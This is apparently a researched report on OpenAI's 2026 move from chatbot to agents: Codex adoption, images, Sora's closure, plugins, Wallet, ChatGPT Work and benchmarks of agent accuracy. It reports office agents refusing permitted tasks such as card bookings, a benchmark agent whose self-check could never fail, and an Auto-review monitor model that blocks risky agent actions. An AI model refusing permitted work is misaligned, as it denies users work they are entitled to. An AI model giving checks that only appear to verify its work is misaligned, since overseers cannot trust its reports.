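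The method may also have inflated the growth. Johnston and colleagues sorted people by what they mostly asked Codex to do in the 30 days before June 11. Anyone who tried Codex in 2025 and gave up before that window would have no label, so the starting count would be too low. But because the labels are based on requests rather than occupations, a marketer who mainly has Codex build web tools would count as a developer, which could make the 20% share too low.

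### Do Codex's users predict what ChatGPT's users will do?

Sottiaux thought they did, so in April he forecast that all office work would follow programming within about six months. *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by late June he was hoping to persuade users and potential investors that OpenAI was about more than chat. OpenAI's researchers made a similar argument, presenting the company's own workforce as an example of "what unfolds when people have broad, low-friction access to capable agentic tools".

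The best support for this is how quickly OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters adopted Codex. They barely used it in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. They switched faster than the company's engineers had. Johnston and colleagues add that engineers were far ahead of everyone else at OpenAI in the second half of 2025, much as they were at its customers' organisations in June 2026. On this reading, other companies are a year or less behind OpenAI.

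But OpenAI was also running training sessions and collecting regular feedback as part of a company-wide push to adopt Codex. Outside the company, the average legal user with an organisational account produced only 1.9% of their output tokens in Codex in June. If other companies need the same push, the change will depend on how much effort their managers put in, and a new button in ChatGPT won't be enough. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all of these figures came from OpenAI.

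Heavy users also make Codex adoption look wider than it is, because Codex's share of all tokens mostly reflects their use. Codex produced 17.6% of all the tokens generated by those same legal users, about nine times the average lawyer's share. If ten lawyers each generate 100 tokens in ChatGPT and one of them generates another 200 in Codex, Codex accounts for 200 of 1,200 tokens, or 17%. But nine of the lawyers have a Codex share of zero and the tenth has 67%, so the average is under 7%. Among engineers outside OpenAI, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but the average engineer's share was 26.8%.

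Codex users were giving it bigger jobs. In a sample of individual users, the share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who requested a task that would take over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times, and the figures include requests that Codex may not have completed.

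Part of the rise could come from people simply sending more requests. If each request has a probability *p* of being that large, a user who sends *n* of them has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of sending at least one. If all users were alike, they would need to send 2.8 times as many requests to explain the one-hour figures, but 14 times as many to explain the eight-hour ones. More requests alone can't account for both, so the jobs themselves probably did get bigger.

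Most users outside OpenAI still worked with one agent at a time. In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of them never ran two Codex tasks at once, while 28.6% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more at once at some point.

For ordinary ChatGPT users, the case is weaker still. Programmers came to Codex with files to change, a way to check the results and a steady supply of tasks. An accountant has at least the files and the tasks. Someone who uses ChatGPT to understand a letter from the hospital may have nothing to delegate, and making Codex easier to find would not change that.

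The growth after July is the first real evidence on this, since it followed Codex's arrival in an app that chatbot users already had. More than 35 million people a week is seven times the June figure and far more than a niche of enthusiasts, but it was only about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly six months after Sottiaux made his prediction. Weekly totals can keep rising even when most newcomers leave, as long as enough others arrive. A better test would be how many people who came to ChatGPT for answers still give an agent work a month or two after first trying it.

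## Image creation and outside apps in ChatGPT

Besides coding, the June plan would steer ChatGPT's users toward making images and using outside services such as Canva and Booking.com. Neither requires an office job or a code repository, so both could suit people who came to ChatGPT for answers. By September 2026, people were making billions of images a week with OpenAI's models. There is much less evidence that people use outside services through ChatGPT, and some large companies have started blocking AI agents.

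### Making and editing images

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on September 8, 2026, with new tools and a new model that address two problems with correcting generated pictures by typing. It is awkward to describe exactly what to change, such as which of six coffee cups should be blue, and a correction can also change parts of the picture that the user liked.

A café owner who wants a poster for a jazz evening can start from a "Poster" template and fill in the details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). She can also type "@Sketch", draw a rough layout and have ChatGPT turn it into a finished image. To change one cup, she taps it and leaves a comment such as "make this blue". ChatGPT carries out these comments when she presses send, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*. She can remove a passer-by from the background with an eraser brush, even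 if she brushes carelessly. She can share the prompt along with the poster so that the bookshop next door can make its own version.

OpenAI says the new model is up to 50% faster than Images 2.0 and better at preserving what the user did not ask to change. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found in early testing that people and pets looked much more like themselves than before. Both reviews are journalists' impressions from brief use, but they agree that editing has become easier.

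OpenAI also kept adding everyday uses. Its release notes list sticker packs for messaging apps in August and, in October, a "Try on" button that shows clothes from a product listing on the user's selfie. On November 4, OpenAI added short GIF animations (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

In September people were making more than 3 billion images a week, and by November 4 billion. That would be about three for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users if they had made them all. The real average is lower because both totals include images requested by developers' programs through the API, which one online shop could use to generate thousands of product photos. OpenAI also said the November total included Codex, which it did not mention for September, so some of the growth could come from a change in what it counted.

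Even so, image creation is clearly popular, and it is mostly a form of chat. The user asks for an image, judges the result and decides what to change. An agent can use the same image model while it builds a slide deck, but the café owner is not delegating the poster the way a programmer delegates a bug. The billions of images are therefore weak evidence of whether people want agents.

Image creation may still help OpenAI sell subscriptions. OpenAI released Images 2.5 to both free and paying users, but with limits. It kept the limits on free users' images when it made their text chats unlimited in August, so those who keep hitting the limits have a reason to pay.

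### Why Sora closed and images stayed

Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, reached the top of the iPhone App Store soon after its launch in September 2025. On March 24, 2026, five days after the superapp plan became public, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, website and developer API, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. OpenAI also ruled out video generation inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

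Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its daily users had peaked at about a million and then fallen to less than half that number. Dividing the loss by fewer than 500,000 people gives more than $2 per daily user per day, or over $60 a month. ChatGPT Plus, which included a limited number of Sora videos, cost $20 a month. (The loss and the user count may not come from the same weeks, so this is only a rough estimate.)

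OpenAI could have afforded the loss of about $30 million a month, or 1.5% of revenue, but computing power was harder to replace than money. Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model, code-named Spud, that ran coding and business products. The Sora team had also proposed training a model to make videos within ChatGPT, but the company refused because of the cost.

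OpenAI gave a similar explanation. A spokesperson told CNN that the company had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*). Sam Altman said that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, which quoted him, denied that focus was a reason for the closure and blamed the computing bill and bored users. These explanations are compatible, since Sora's heavy use of computing mattered mainly because other products needed that capacity. Copyright holders had also objected to Sora, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

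Most of these problems are smaller for still images. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, and although a video model doesn't generate each one from scratch, the clip still takes far more computing than a single image. Sora was also a separate app that had to attract its own audience, while image creation is available to people already using ChatGPT. Businesses use product photos, flyers and presentation illustrations, so images fit the turn toward paying customers better than a feed of AI videos did.

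### How an outside service works inside ChatGPT

The apps that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2025 rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model find and call an outside service's tools. Anthropic published it in 2024. Without a shared standard, a hotel site would need to build a separate connection for every AI product.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, for two people and under €150 a night. The details here are made up, but with Booking.com connected, the request would go through these steps:

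1. Booking.com runs a server that supplies a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool needs. One might be a hotel search that needs a city, dates, the number of guests and a maximum price.
2. The model reads the descriptions together with the user's message. It picks the hotel search and fills in the inputs. If the user has not given exact dates, ChatGPT can ask for them.
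3. If the tool needs the user's account, for example to apply a member discount, the user signs in with Booking.com and approves the access. Booking.com then gives ChatGPT a revocable permission, so the model never needs the password.
4. ChatGPT sends the request. Booking.com's server searches its own database and returns a list of hotels as data, sometimes with an interactive panel such as a map or a row of photos.
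5. The model uses the data to write its answer. If the user then asks for somewhere quieter, it can search again or compare the hotels it already has.
6. The user chooses a hotel and confirms the booking, perhaps on Booking.com's own page.

This differs from Operator, which had to find the search box on a web page and click through the calendar. A tool call skips the page, so it is faster and a redesign of the website can't break it. But the service has to build the tools first, and the model can do only what those tools allow.

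The last step varies between services. In the cryptocurrency company MoonPay's app, a user can ask for $100 of Bitcoin, get a link to a pre-filled order, and pay at MoonPay's own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats*. For restaurants, ChatGPT shows available tables in the conversation, and the user books one by selecting a time.

ChatGPT's default setting for plugins is to "allow low-risk actions", because approving every step would be tedious. Once a user has connected a service, ChatGPT can look things up there without asking each time, but it still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing someone. In September, OpenAI extended this default to new connections to its Health feature and wrote that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Since most users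 chose this even for medical records, frequent approval requests would probably put off many users of a hotel app.

### From apps and custom GPTs to plugins

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's App Directory with a Plugin Directory. Its plugins, like the Codex plugins launched in June, can combine several apps with skills. For example, the Healthcare Public Data plugin for clinicians combines nine apps that search sources such as clinical trials and Medicare data. Existing app connections kept working. The same directory served ordinary conversations, Codex and ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released the same day.

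OpenAI then made plugins more like small programs. Since late September, they have been able to add sidebars, forms and file editors to ChatGPT. Some can also start an automated task when something changes in a connected service, such as a new message arriving in a chat channel.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose with instructions and reference files. A shop might have one that answers staff questions from its returns policy, but staff have to know it exists and open it before asking. A plugin can hold the same instructions and files, but it works alongside the user's other connected services. The change fits the idea of one assistant that users can ask for anything, but people have to rebuild or migrate custom GPTs that already work.

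The schedule depends on the type of account. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives these dates for Enterprise customers:

| Date | Change for Enterprise customers |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | Most can no longer create custom GPTs |
| December 11, 2026 | Standard retirement date |
| February 11, 2027 | Retirement date for those with an approved delay and for workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP security rules |

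Users on other plans have to follow the notices for their own accounts, but some could lose a GPT on the Enterprise schedule because the date depends on where its creator built it. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT will not necessarily get access to the plugin that replaces it. A student who relies on a free study helper built in a company's workspace could therefore lose it even if the company moves it to a plugin. A thread about these access concerns on OpenAI's developer forum had 112 replies and more than 4,300 views by November 18.

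### Purchases, from Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its first attempt to let people buy things in ChatGPT, on September 29, 2025. Shoppers could pay without leaving the conversation, and the merchant paid OpenAI a fee. According to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025), OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed.

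OpenAI "quickly pivoted away" from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). ChatGPT went back to helping people choose a product, and they bought it elsewhere.

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet lets agents make purchases. At first it works only with dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a payment token, a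 substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent pays with this token, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

The agent never has the card number, so a malicious web page can't make it leak the number. The approval step gives the user a chance to notice a wrong item or price, and the user keeps the card's usual protection in eligible disputes, for example over a defective product. But approval only helps if the user reads the requests, and someone who gets ten a day may stop reading them. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods.

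Wallet is also easier for shops to adopt than a special checkout would be. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, as long as their websites let the agent in and their fraud checks don't reject it. Those are real obstacles, because an agent filling a basket looks much like the automated programs that shops try to keep out. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses and is working with fraud-prevention companies such as Forter and Riskified.

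In November, only adult Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards could use Wallet, so it was too early to tell from its use whether people want to delegate their shopping. OpenAI was not yet taking a cut of purchases.

### What partners gain and what they risk

OpenAI has published weekly totals for ChatGPT, its agents and its images, but it has not given a comparable number in its announcements of apps and plugins. Johnston and colleagues found that 22% of ChatGPT exchanges involved a tool, but that figure includes web searches, so the share that involved an outside app could be tiny.

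In August, OpenAI changed its rankings on the web and mobile to favor plugins that people keep using after they install them. This indirectly suggests that getting people to come back was a problem, since OpenAI would have had little reason to make the change if people used most plugins regularly. The evidence is weak, though, because app stores of all kinds fill up with things that people try once.

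Partners can gain customers from ChatGPT's audience and may also save money on AI. In a limited preview that began in September, some Plus and Pro subscribers can let a participating app draw on the model allowance in their ChatGPT plan, so the app's maker does not pay for that use.

Whether a shop gains from sales through ChatGPT depends on how many of those customers would have bought from it anyway. Suppose it makes a profit of *m* on each sale before paying a fee of *f* to ChatGPT's owner, and a share *s* of the buyers would have come to it directly. Its average gain per sale is

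*m*(1 − *s*) − *f*.

To use invented numbers, a shop that makes a $10 profit per sale before a $2 fee comes out ahead only if fewer than 80% of the buyers would have come anyway. Wallet has no fee for now, so any additional customer is a gain, apart from the cost of adapting the website. A well-known brand whose customers mostly come directly has the least to gain and would be the first to lose money if OpenAI introduced a fee.

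The formula leaves out the longer-term risk that a partner becomes an interchangeable supplier if the model selects which service to call. On its own website, Booking.com decides which hotels appear first and can offer the traveller a rental car. In ChatGPT, the model may send the same request to a competitor, and the traveller may not notice which company handled the booking.

Restaurant booking already works somewhat like this. Someone in Chicago who asks ChatGPT for a table on Saturday can get times from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, and probably doesn't care which service ChatGPT uses. Outside North America, the feature uses only OpenTable.

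OpenAI's rules for Instant Checkout show how it could use this power. Fortune reported that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered price, availability, quality and whether each merchant had enabled Instant Checkout. Merchants had to pay the fee to use Instant Checkout, so even if the size of the fee didn't affect the ranking, a shop that refused to take part could rank below one that did.

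The risk is smaller for services that hold something the user can't get elsewhere. ChatGPT can't replace Gmail with another provider when the user wants to find an old email. Canva is partly protected, because a company that keeps its designs, fonts and logos there has a reason to stay. But someone who just needs a flyer can now choose a template in ChatGPT Images without opening Canva, so OpenAI is competing with a partner it planned to promote. MCP gives partners some protection, since they can offer much the same tools to Claude or another assistant rather than depend on ChatGPT alone.

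Some companies don't want AI agents using their sites. United Airlines said on November 11 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, according to Constantin, who also lists Schwab and JPMorgan as blocking them. These companies may worry as much about fraud and account security as about losing direct contact with customers. An airline or shop that large can refuse because people will come to its website anyway, but a small hotel that depends on others to send it guests has much less choice.

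## ChatGPT Work, the agent launched in July 2026

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, the office agent at the center of its plan for ChatGPT. Users can ask it for a budget report, and it will collect the figures from connected apps, build the spreadsheet and repeat the job next month. Unlike the ChatGPT agent of 2025, it can also use files and programs on the user's own computer. It is less clear how often its work is good enough to use. In a demanding independent test of financial spreadsheets, the best of about 20 agents passed only 16% of the tasks.

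### Three modes in one app

ChatGPT Work uses Codex's technology and runs on GPT-5.6 or later models. The desktop app, which absorbed the Codex app, has three modes. Chat is for questions, Work is for longer tasks that produce a document, spreadsheet, presentation or small web app, and Codex is for software. All three were available there on every plan, including Free. On the web and on phones, Work went first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers, with Plus and Business to follow within days.

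Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app's development, said that Work and Codex have the same abilities and differ in "the experience that you have around it", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp*. In the spring, OpenAI had wanted to spare people a choice between modes, but the app still left that choice to the user. When asked why the app did not work out the right mode by itself, Ambrosino replied that OpenAI often can't tell what the user wants.

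OpenAI's training guide *ChatGPT Work for finance teams* (2026) illustrates the choice between Chat and Work with an employee who wants to know which proposed change to a sales forecast has the largest downside. She attaches one workbook in Chat and quickly gets an answer, a possible $5.8 million shortfall in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If she wants to compare that workbook with notes from the regions and get a new workbook listing what is still unresolved, she uses Work. OpenAI advises people to choose by the job, not by the size or type of the file.

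By early December, the Work and Codex modes offered the new GPT-6.2 models, while Chat kept its existing ones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*.

### A month-end budget report from request to revision

OpenAI's *Review budget vs. actuals*, a guide to preparing a budget variance report, rates the job as easy and lists its time as 30 minutes. The guide predates the July merger and mentions only Codex, but OpenAI has since moved its finance workflows to ChatGPT Work.

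Here is how it might go for an accountant at a chain of bakeries (an invented example that follows OpenAI's two guides):

1. She puts three files in a Google Drive folder: the budget, an export of actual spending from the accounting system, and the notes her colleagues made while closing the month's books. She connects Drive and Slack through plugins and asks Work for an editable workbook. She names the folder, because OpenAI advises against having the agent search a whole drive, and tells Work not to change the source files.
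2. Work breaks the job into smaller steps. It opens the files and matches each line of spending to a budget category. A payment to a caterer could belong to marketing or to staff costs, and the prompt tells Work to flag such lines instead of forcing a match.
3. It calculates the variances. If a department budgeted *B* and spent *A*, the variance is *A* − *B* in dollars and (*A* − *B*)/*B* as a percentage. Marketing planned $50,000 and spent $62,000, so it is $12,000 or 24% over. Work marks this as unfavorable because it is an expense, while revenue above plan would be favorable. It puts formulas in the cells, so the accountant can see where each number comes from.
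4. It looks for explanations in the notes. If they mention a trade fair that moved forward a month, Work can give that as the reason and cite the note. If they don't explain the overspending, it lists the item as an open question.
5. It creates the workbook, with the original data, the matches, the variances and a summary.
6. The accountant has also asked Work to send the open questions to the department heads. It drafts the messages and pauses for her approval before sending them.
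7. She asks Work to audit the workbook for doubtful matches, broken formulas and explanations that a person should review. Then she picks one important figure and asks for the exact cells behind it. She can fix a label in the file herself, or stay in the same conversation and ask for a breakdown by shop.

She can follow the work while it runs, answer questions and change direction. When the result is right, she can save the method as a skill for her colleagues.

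The accountant still has plenty to do in OpenAI's finance demonstration. The prompt for the forecast workbook runs to more than 150 words, and it is followed by eight questions for checking the result, including whether Work left missing inputs unresolved or filled them with guesses. Writing that prompt and answering those questions requires someone who already knows what a good report looks like.

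### In the cloud or on the user's computer

Work runs on OpenAI's computers when used on the web or on a phone. In the desktop app, users can choose to run it there or on their own computers.

| | In OpenAI's cloud | On the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Where to use it | Web, phone or desktop app | Desktop app |
| Files it can open | Uploaded files and files in connected services | Also local files and folders, with permission |
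| What it can operate | A remote browser | The app's built-in browser and other desktop programs |
| When the computer is off | Continues | Stops |

The accountant's report can run in the cloud because her files are on Google Drive. If the spending export were only on her laptop, she would have to upload it or run the job locally.

OpenAI says it may store messages and context from a task in the cloud even when the task runs on the user's computer. A company that wants to keep confidential figures on its own computers therefore can't rely on the local setting alone.

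### Websites, logins and computer use

If a service has a plugin, Work can call its tools directly. Otherwise it may be able to use the website, as Operator did. At launch the cloud browser worked only on public pages, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could look for an open table at a restaurant or fill in forms to request quotes from several plumbers, but it stopped when a site required a password or payment. That ruled out a lot of everyday paperwork, since utility accounts, insurance portals and most booking systems require a login.

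On August 25, OpenAI removed much of this limit for Plus and Pro subscribers. When a site asks for a login, ChatGPT shows the page to the user, who enters the password by hand or with a password manager. Work then continues the task. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password and that ChatGPT does not store it. The company's suggested tasks include booking an appointment at the motor vehicle office, filling in passport renewal forms and checking the price of an X-ray through an insurer's website. Work still asks before completing a reservation or payment.

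The user may stay signed in for later tasks. This is convenient for repeated jobs, but the remote browser keeps access to the account until the session ends or the user deletes the browsing data.

The desktop app has a built-in browser, where the user can watch the agent, inspect a page and leave comments on it. Work can use the browser to edit files in Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Since August 31, it can also use tools that websites provide on their pages through a standard called WebMCP. For example, a hotel's site could offer a search tool, which ChatGPT would find when it opened the page, without needing a plugin.

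The desktop app's computer use feature lets Work operate programs that have neither a plugin nor a website. An accountant with an old bookkeeping program could have Work open it, click through the menus and export the month's spending. Work can do this in the background while she uses the computer. The Linux version, which OpenAI released as a preview in August, could operate a browser but no other programs.

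### The short life of Atlas

OpenAI had previously tried to bring agents to the web with its own browser. It introduced ChatGPT Atlas on October 21, 2025, hoping people would start with ChatGPT when they went online (Oreskovic, 2025, *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*). Atlas looked and worked much like an ordinary browser, with ChatGPT built in.

When the new desktop app arrived in July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on August 9, less than ten months after its launch. Users had about 30 days to save their data and had to export their bookmarks themselves, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app's built-in browser took over the longer agent tasks. For people who only wanted ChatGPT next to the page they were reading, OpenAI offered a Chrome extension, which was also available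 for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi by the end of August.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the closure more of a reshuffle than a retreat and connected it to OpenAI's wish to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. That fits what Fidji Simo told staff in March. The extension also lets people keep the browser they are used to, with their bookmarks and passwords, whereas Atlas required them to switch. OpenAI did not mention this advantage in its announcement.

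### Scheduled Tasks and Sites

Once the accountant is happy with her report, she can have Work repeat it every month. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a job once, correcting it, and then scheduling it in the same conversation. She should ask for a new workbook each time so that a later run doesn't overwrite an earlier workbook. Her source files need to be in a connected service such as Google Drive, because a task she creates in a ChatGPT project can't open that project's files. If the job needs a file on her laptop, the laptop has to be on with the app running.

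Free and Go users can have 3 active scheduled tasks, Plus subscribers 5, Business and Edu users 10, and Pro and Enterprise users 15, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Free users can run a task at most once a day. Paying users can run one every hour and set an exact time.

Since August 25, a task can also start in response to a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The user sets a trigger, a condition and an instruction. For the bakery chain, the trigger could be a new email, the condition could be a subject line saying the books are closed, and the instruction could be to build the variance report. Free and Go users don't have this feature.

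A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, which is the same rate. ChatGPT may group several events into one run, so a busy Slack channel won't necessarily use up the limit.

If a scheduled run reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user responds, so a report due at 7:30 could still be unfinished when she gets to her desk at nine. Most of OpenAI's examples avoid this delay because Work prepares a file and notifies the user without contacting anyone else.

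Work can also publish its results through Sites, which OpenAI opened to ChatGPT users as a public beta on July 9. The accountant could turn her report into a dashboard where each shop manager looks up his own costs, and ChatGPT could update it when the figures change. Ambrosino said OpenAI had used the app to make sites for tracking product launches, including this one. In September, OpenAI let eligible owners share a Site with named people outside their organization and schedule regular updates. A live dashboard saves everyone from emailing spreadsheets, but if Work updates it automatically, all the shop managers can see a wrong number before the accountant has checked it.

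### Approvals, administrators and a second model

Users decide which apps and files Work can access. Work is supposed to ask for confirmation before doing anything that is hard to undo or commits the user, such as changing an account or making a reservation. Users can assign tasks by voice, but on the web and on phones they have to approve actions on the screen.

Company administrators can turn cloud and local Work on or off separately for different groups of employees. They can also restrict plugins, browser use, network access and sensitive actions in connected systems. Employees on Enterprise and Edu plans can't create event-triggered tasks until an administrator allows them. Chat stays available under every setting, so a company can keep the chatbot without the agent. OpenAI provides compliance staff with a record of conversations and actions, but the record excludes the links employees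 use to share scheduled tasks with each other.

To reduce approval requests to the user, OpenAI uses Auto-review, in which a second model makes some of the approval decisions. When the main agent tries to go beyond what its settings allow, such as by opening a new website, the second model reviews the conversation, the relevant tool results and the proposed action. It then allows the action or refuses it with a reason. After a refusal, the main agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.

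OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which describes the Codex version, says the reviewer should block attempts to send private data to untrusted places, search for passwords, weaken security, or cause irreversible damage. For example, if Work proposes uploading a workbook of everyone's salaries to an unknown file-conversion website, the reviewer should refuse.

OpenAI acknowledges that the reviewer can make mistakes and checks only actions that need approval, so a wrong total in the salary workbook would not trigger a review. The user, not auto-review, still decides requests to operate desktop programs.

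OpenAI did not want Work to be too cautious either. Ambrosino complained that office agents often "nerf [weaken] things that coding can just do", and said OpenAI was trying to avoid this. Some agents, for instance, refuse to book anything with a credit card. OpenAI wanted Work to ask for permission in such cases and then go ahead. In July, Work could not yet do this on the web or on phones, because the cloud browser could not make payments.

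OpenAI was more restrained about using past conversations. ChatGPT has years of them, and Work might use them to book the right barber for someone who once asked about local ones. After some internal debate, OpenAI decided that Work would not rely heavily on the information ChatGPT had about a user unless the user asked it to, according to Big Technology. This makes it less likely that something from a private chat ends up in a report for the user's employer, but users have to explain more at the start of a task. By mid-August, however, some paying users were seeing suggestions on ChatGPT's home page drawn from their conversations and connected tools.

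### What OpenAI and Zapier report

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave examples from its own staff. The finance team used Work to find, reconcile and check data, cutting the month-end close and forecasting from days to hours. In sales, Work turned notes from a customer conversation into a tailored demonstration product within 24 hours, which normally takes weeks. OpenAI has also collected 16 workflows from its finance employees, mostly through their LinkedIn posts.

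One early customer, Angela Ferrante, a marketing executive at the software company Zapier, used Work to build a system that reviews thousands of sales leads a month. It traced customers through Zapier's records and email and found where nobody had followed up. According to OpenAI, the system revealed "seven figures in potential sales". It also produces a weekly dashboard for executives.

These accounts are useful examples of what people try to do with Work, but much weaker evidence of how well it does those tasks, because OpenAI chose them and gave no error rates. The "days to hours" claim would be more informative with a count of the hours staff spent checking the results, and Zapier may never close the potential sales.

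### Independent tests of finished work

Some tests rank models. On the day Work came out, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the new model, scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The firm's newer test, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, has 91 tasks from four simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. In early December, Anthropic's models held ten of the top fifteen places and OpenAI's held none (a model run at different effort levels can appear more than once). Such rankings can help a company choose a supplier, but even the top model may not be good enough for the job.

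*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tests the accountant's kind of work more directly. It gave about 20 agents 101 financial modeling tasks. Each agent received the inputs and instructions and had to build the spreadsheet from scratch. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook had to get every answer right and break only a few of up to 125 other rules, such as having clear labels, formulas that others can follow, and dates that are easy to change.

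The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, running in Codex, which passed 16% of the tasks. With 101 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone means the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 24%. The same model did much worse in ChatGPT. The numbers were about equally accurate across commercial products, so the difference came mostly from how the workbooks were built and laid out. This gap is hard to reconcile with Ambrosino's remark that Work and Codex have the same abilities, though the test used the command-line version of Codex rather than the desktop app.

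The 16% should not be read as the share of spreadsheets that an employer would accept. The researchers did not test people on the same tasks, and a rushed analyst might break plenty of the layout rules too. But accuracy alone was also poor. On tasks of medium difficulty and above, the top agent got all the answers right 59% of the time, and on the hardest ones 45%. (OpenAI and Anthropic both helped fund the research.)

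Across all agents, 44% of the inaccurate attempts came from misreading the instructions and 28% from a lack of professional judgment. One agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Another compared actual gross profit, including some other income, with a budget figure that left this income out, which could make a variance report misleading. In one task, seven agents gave a balance of $933.6 million instead of the requested change in that balance, $26.4 million. Stronger models made far fewer technical errors than weaker ones, but not fewer errors of reading or judgment.

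Asking an agent to check its own workbook may not catch such mistakes. Poeltl and colleagues found that many built-in checks only confirmed that a workbook was internally consistent. In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it fell between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does.

Reports often come with slides or a memo, and the numbers in them have to match. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3. The best combination of model and software scored 42 out of 100 across 240 office tasks, but only 31 on those that mixed several types of file. OpenAI's models were not tested and might do better.

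*LifeVal* (2026), which appears to be OpenAI's own work, compares five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on 169 consumer tasks outside the office. It finds that wrong information or advice was the most persistent type of failure. The models often missed key facts in the user's personal conversations. GPT-6 Astra, which the paper calls OpenAI's "most aligned model yet", more often left a required action undone or reported that it could not find or verify something.

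An agent has to get a recurring task right every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on simulated business tasks and measured how often they failed.

| Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol failures | GPT-6 Astra failures |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| Travel | 39.7% | 44.1% |
| Car insurance | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| Online bank support | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| IT and HR at a consulting firm | 42.5% | 43.2% |

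The newer model failed more often in three of the five areas. The models were tested in a simulated workplace rather than in ChatGPT Work, whose plugins and approval requests could prevent some failures.

Even a much lower failure rate adds up over repeated runs. If a monthly report has a 95% chance of being right each time, independently of the other months, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.95¹², or 54%. In practice the runs are not independent, because the same instructions may work well for months and then fail when the company adds a new type of cost. A correct report in January is limited evidence that the June report will be correct.

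## How users received the new app and what OpenAI changed

The desktop app that OpenAI released on July 9, 2026 opened in Work and moved ordinary chat to a small pop-up window. After a week of complaints, OpenAI made chat the opening screen again. Users clearly wanted easy access to chat, but the app had also launched without their old conversations, so the complaints are weak evidence about whether they wanted agents. OpenAI kept improving chat through the autumn, and the phone layout it introduced at the end of the year still put chat first.

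### What happened on July 9

OpenAI built the new app on Codex, not on ChatGPT. People who had the Codex app got it as a normal update, which renamed their app ChatGPT and kept their projects. The app still opened in Codex. People who had the ChatGPT app had to download the new one, and the old one became ChatGPT Classic if it stayed on their computer. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Classic would still get new models and bug fixes. Only the new app had Work and Codex.

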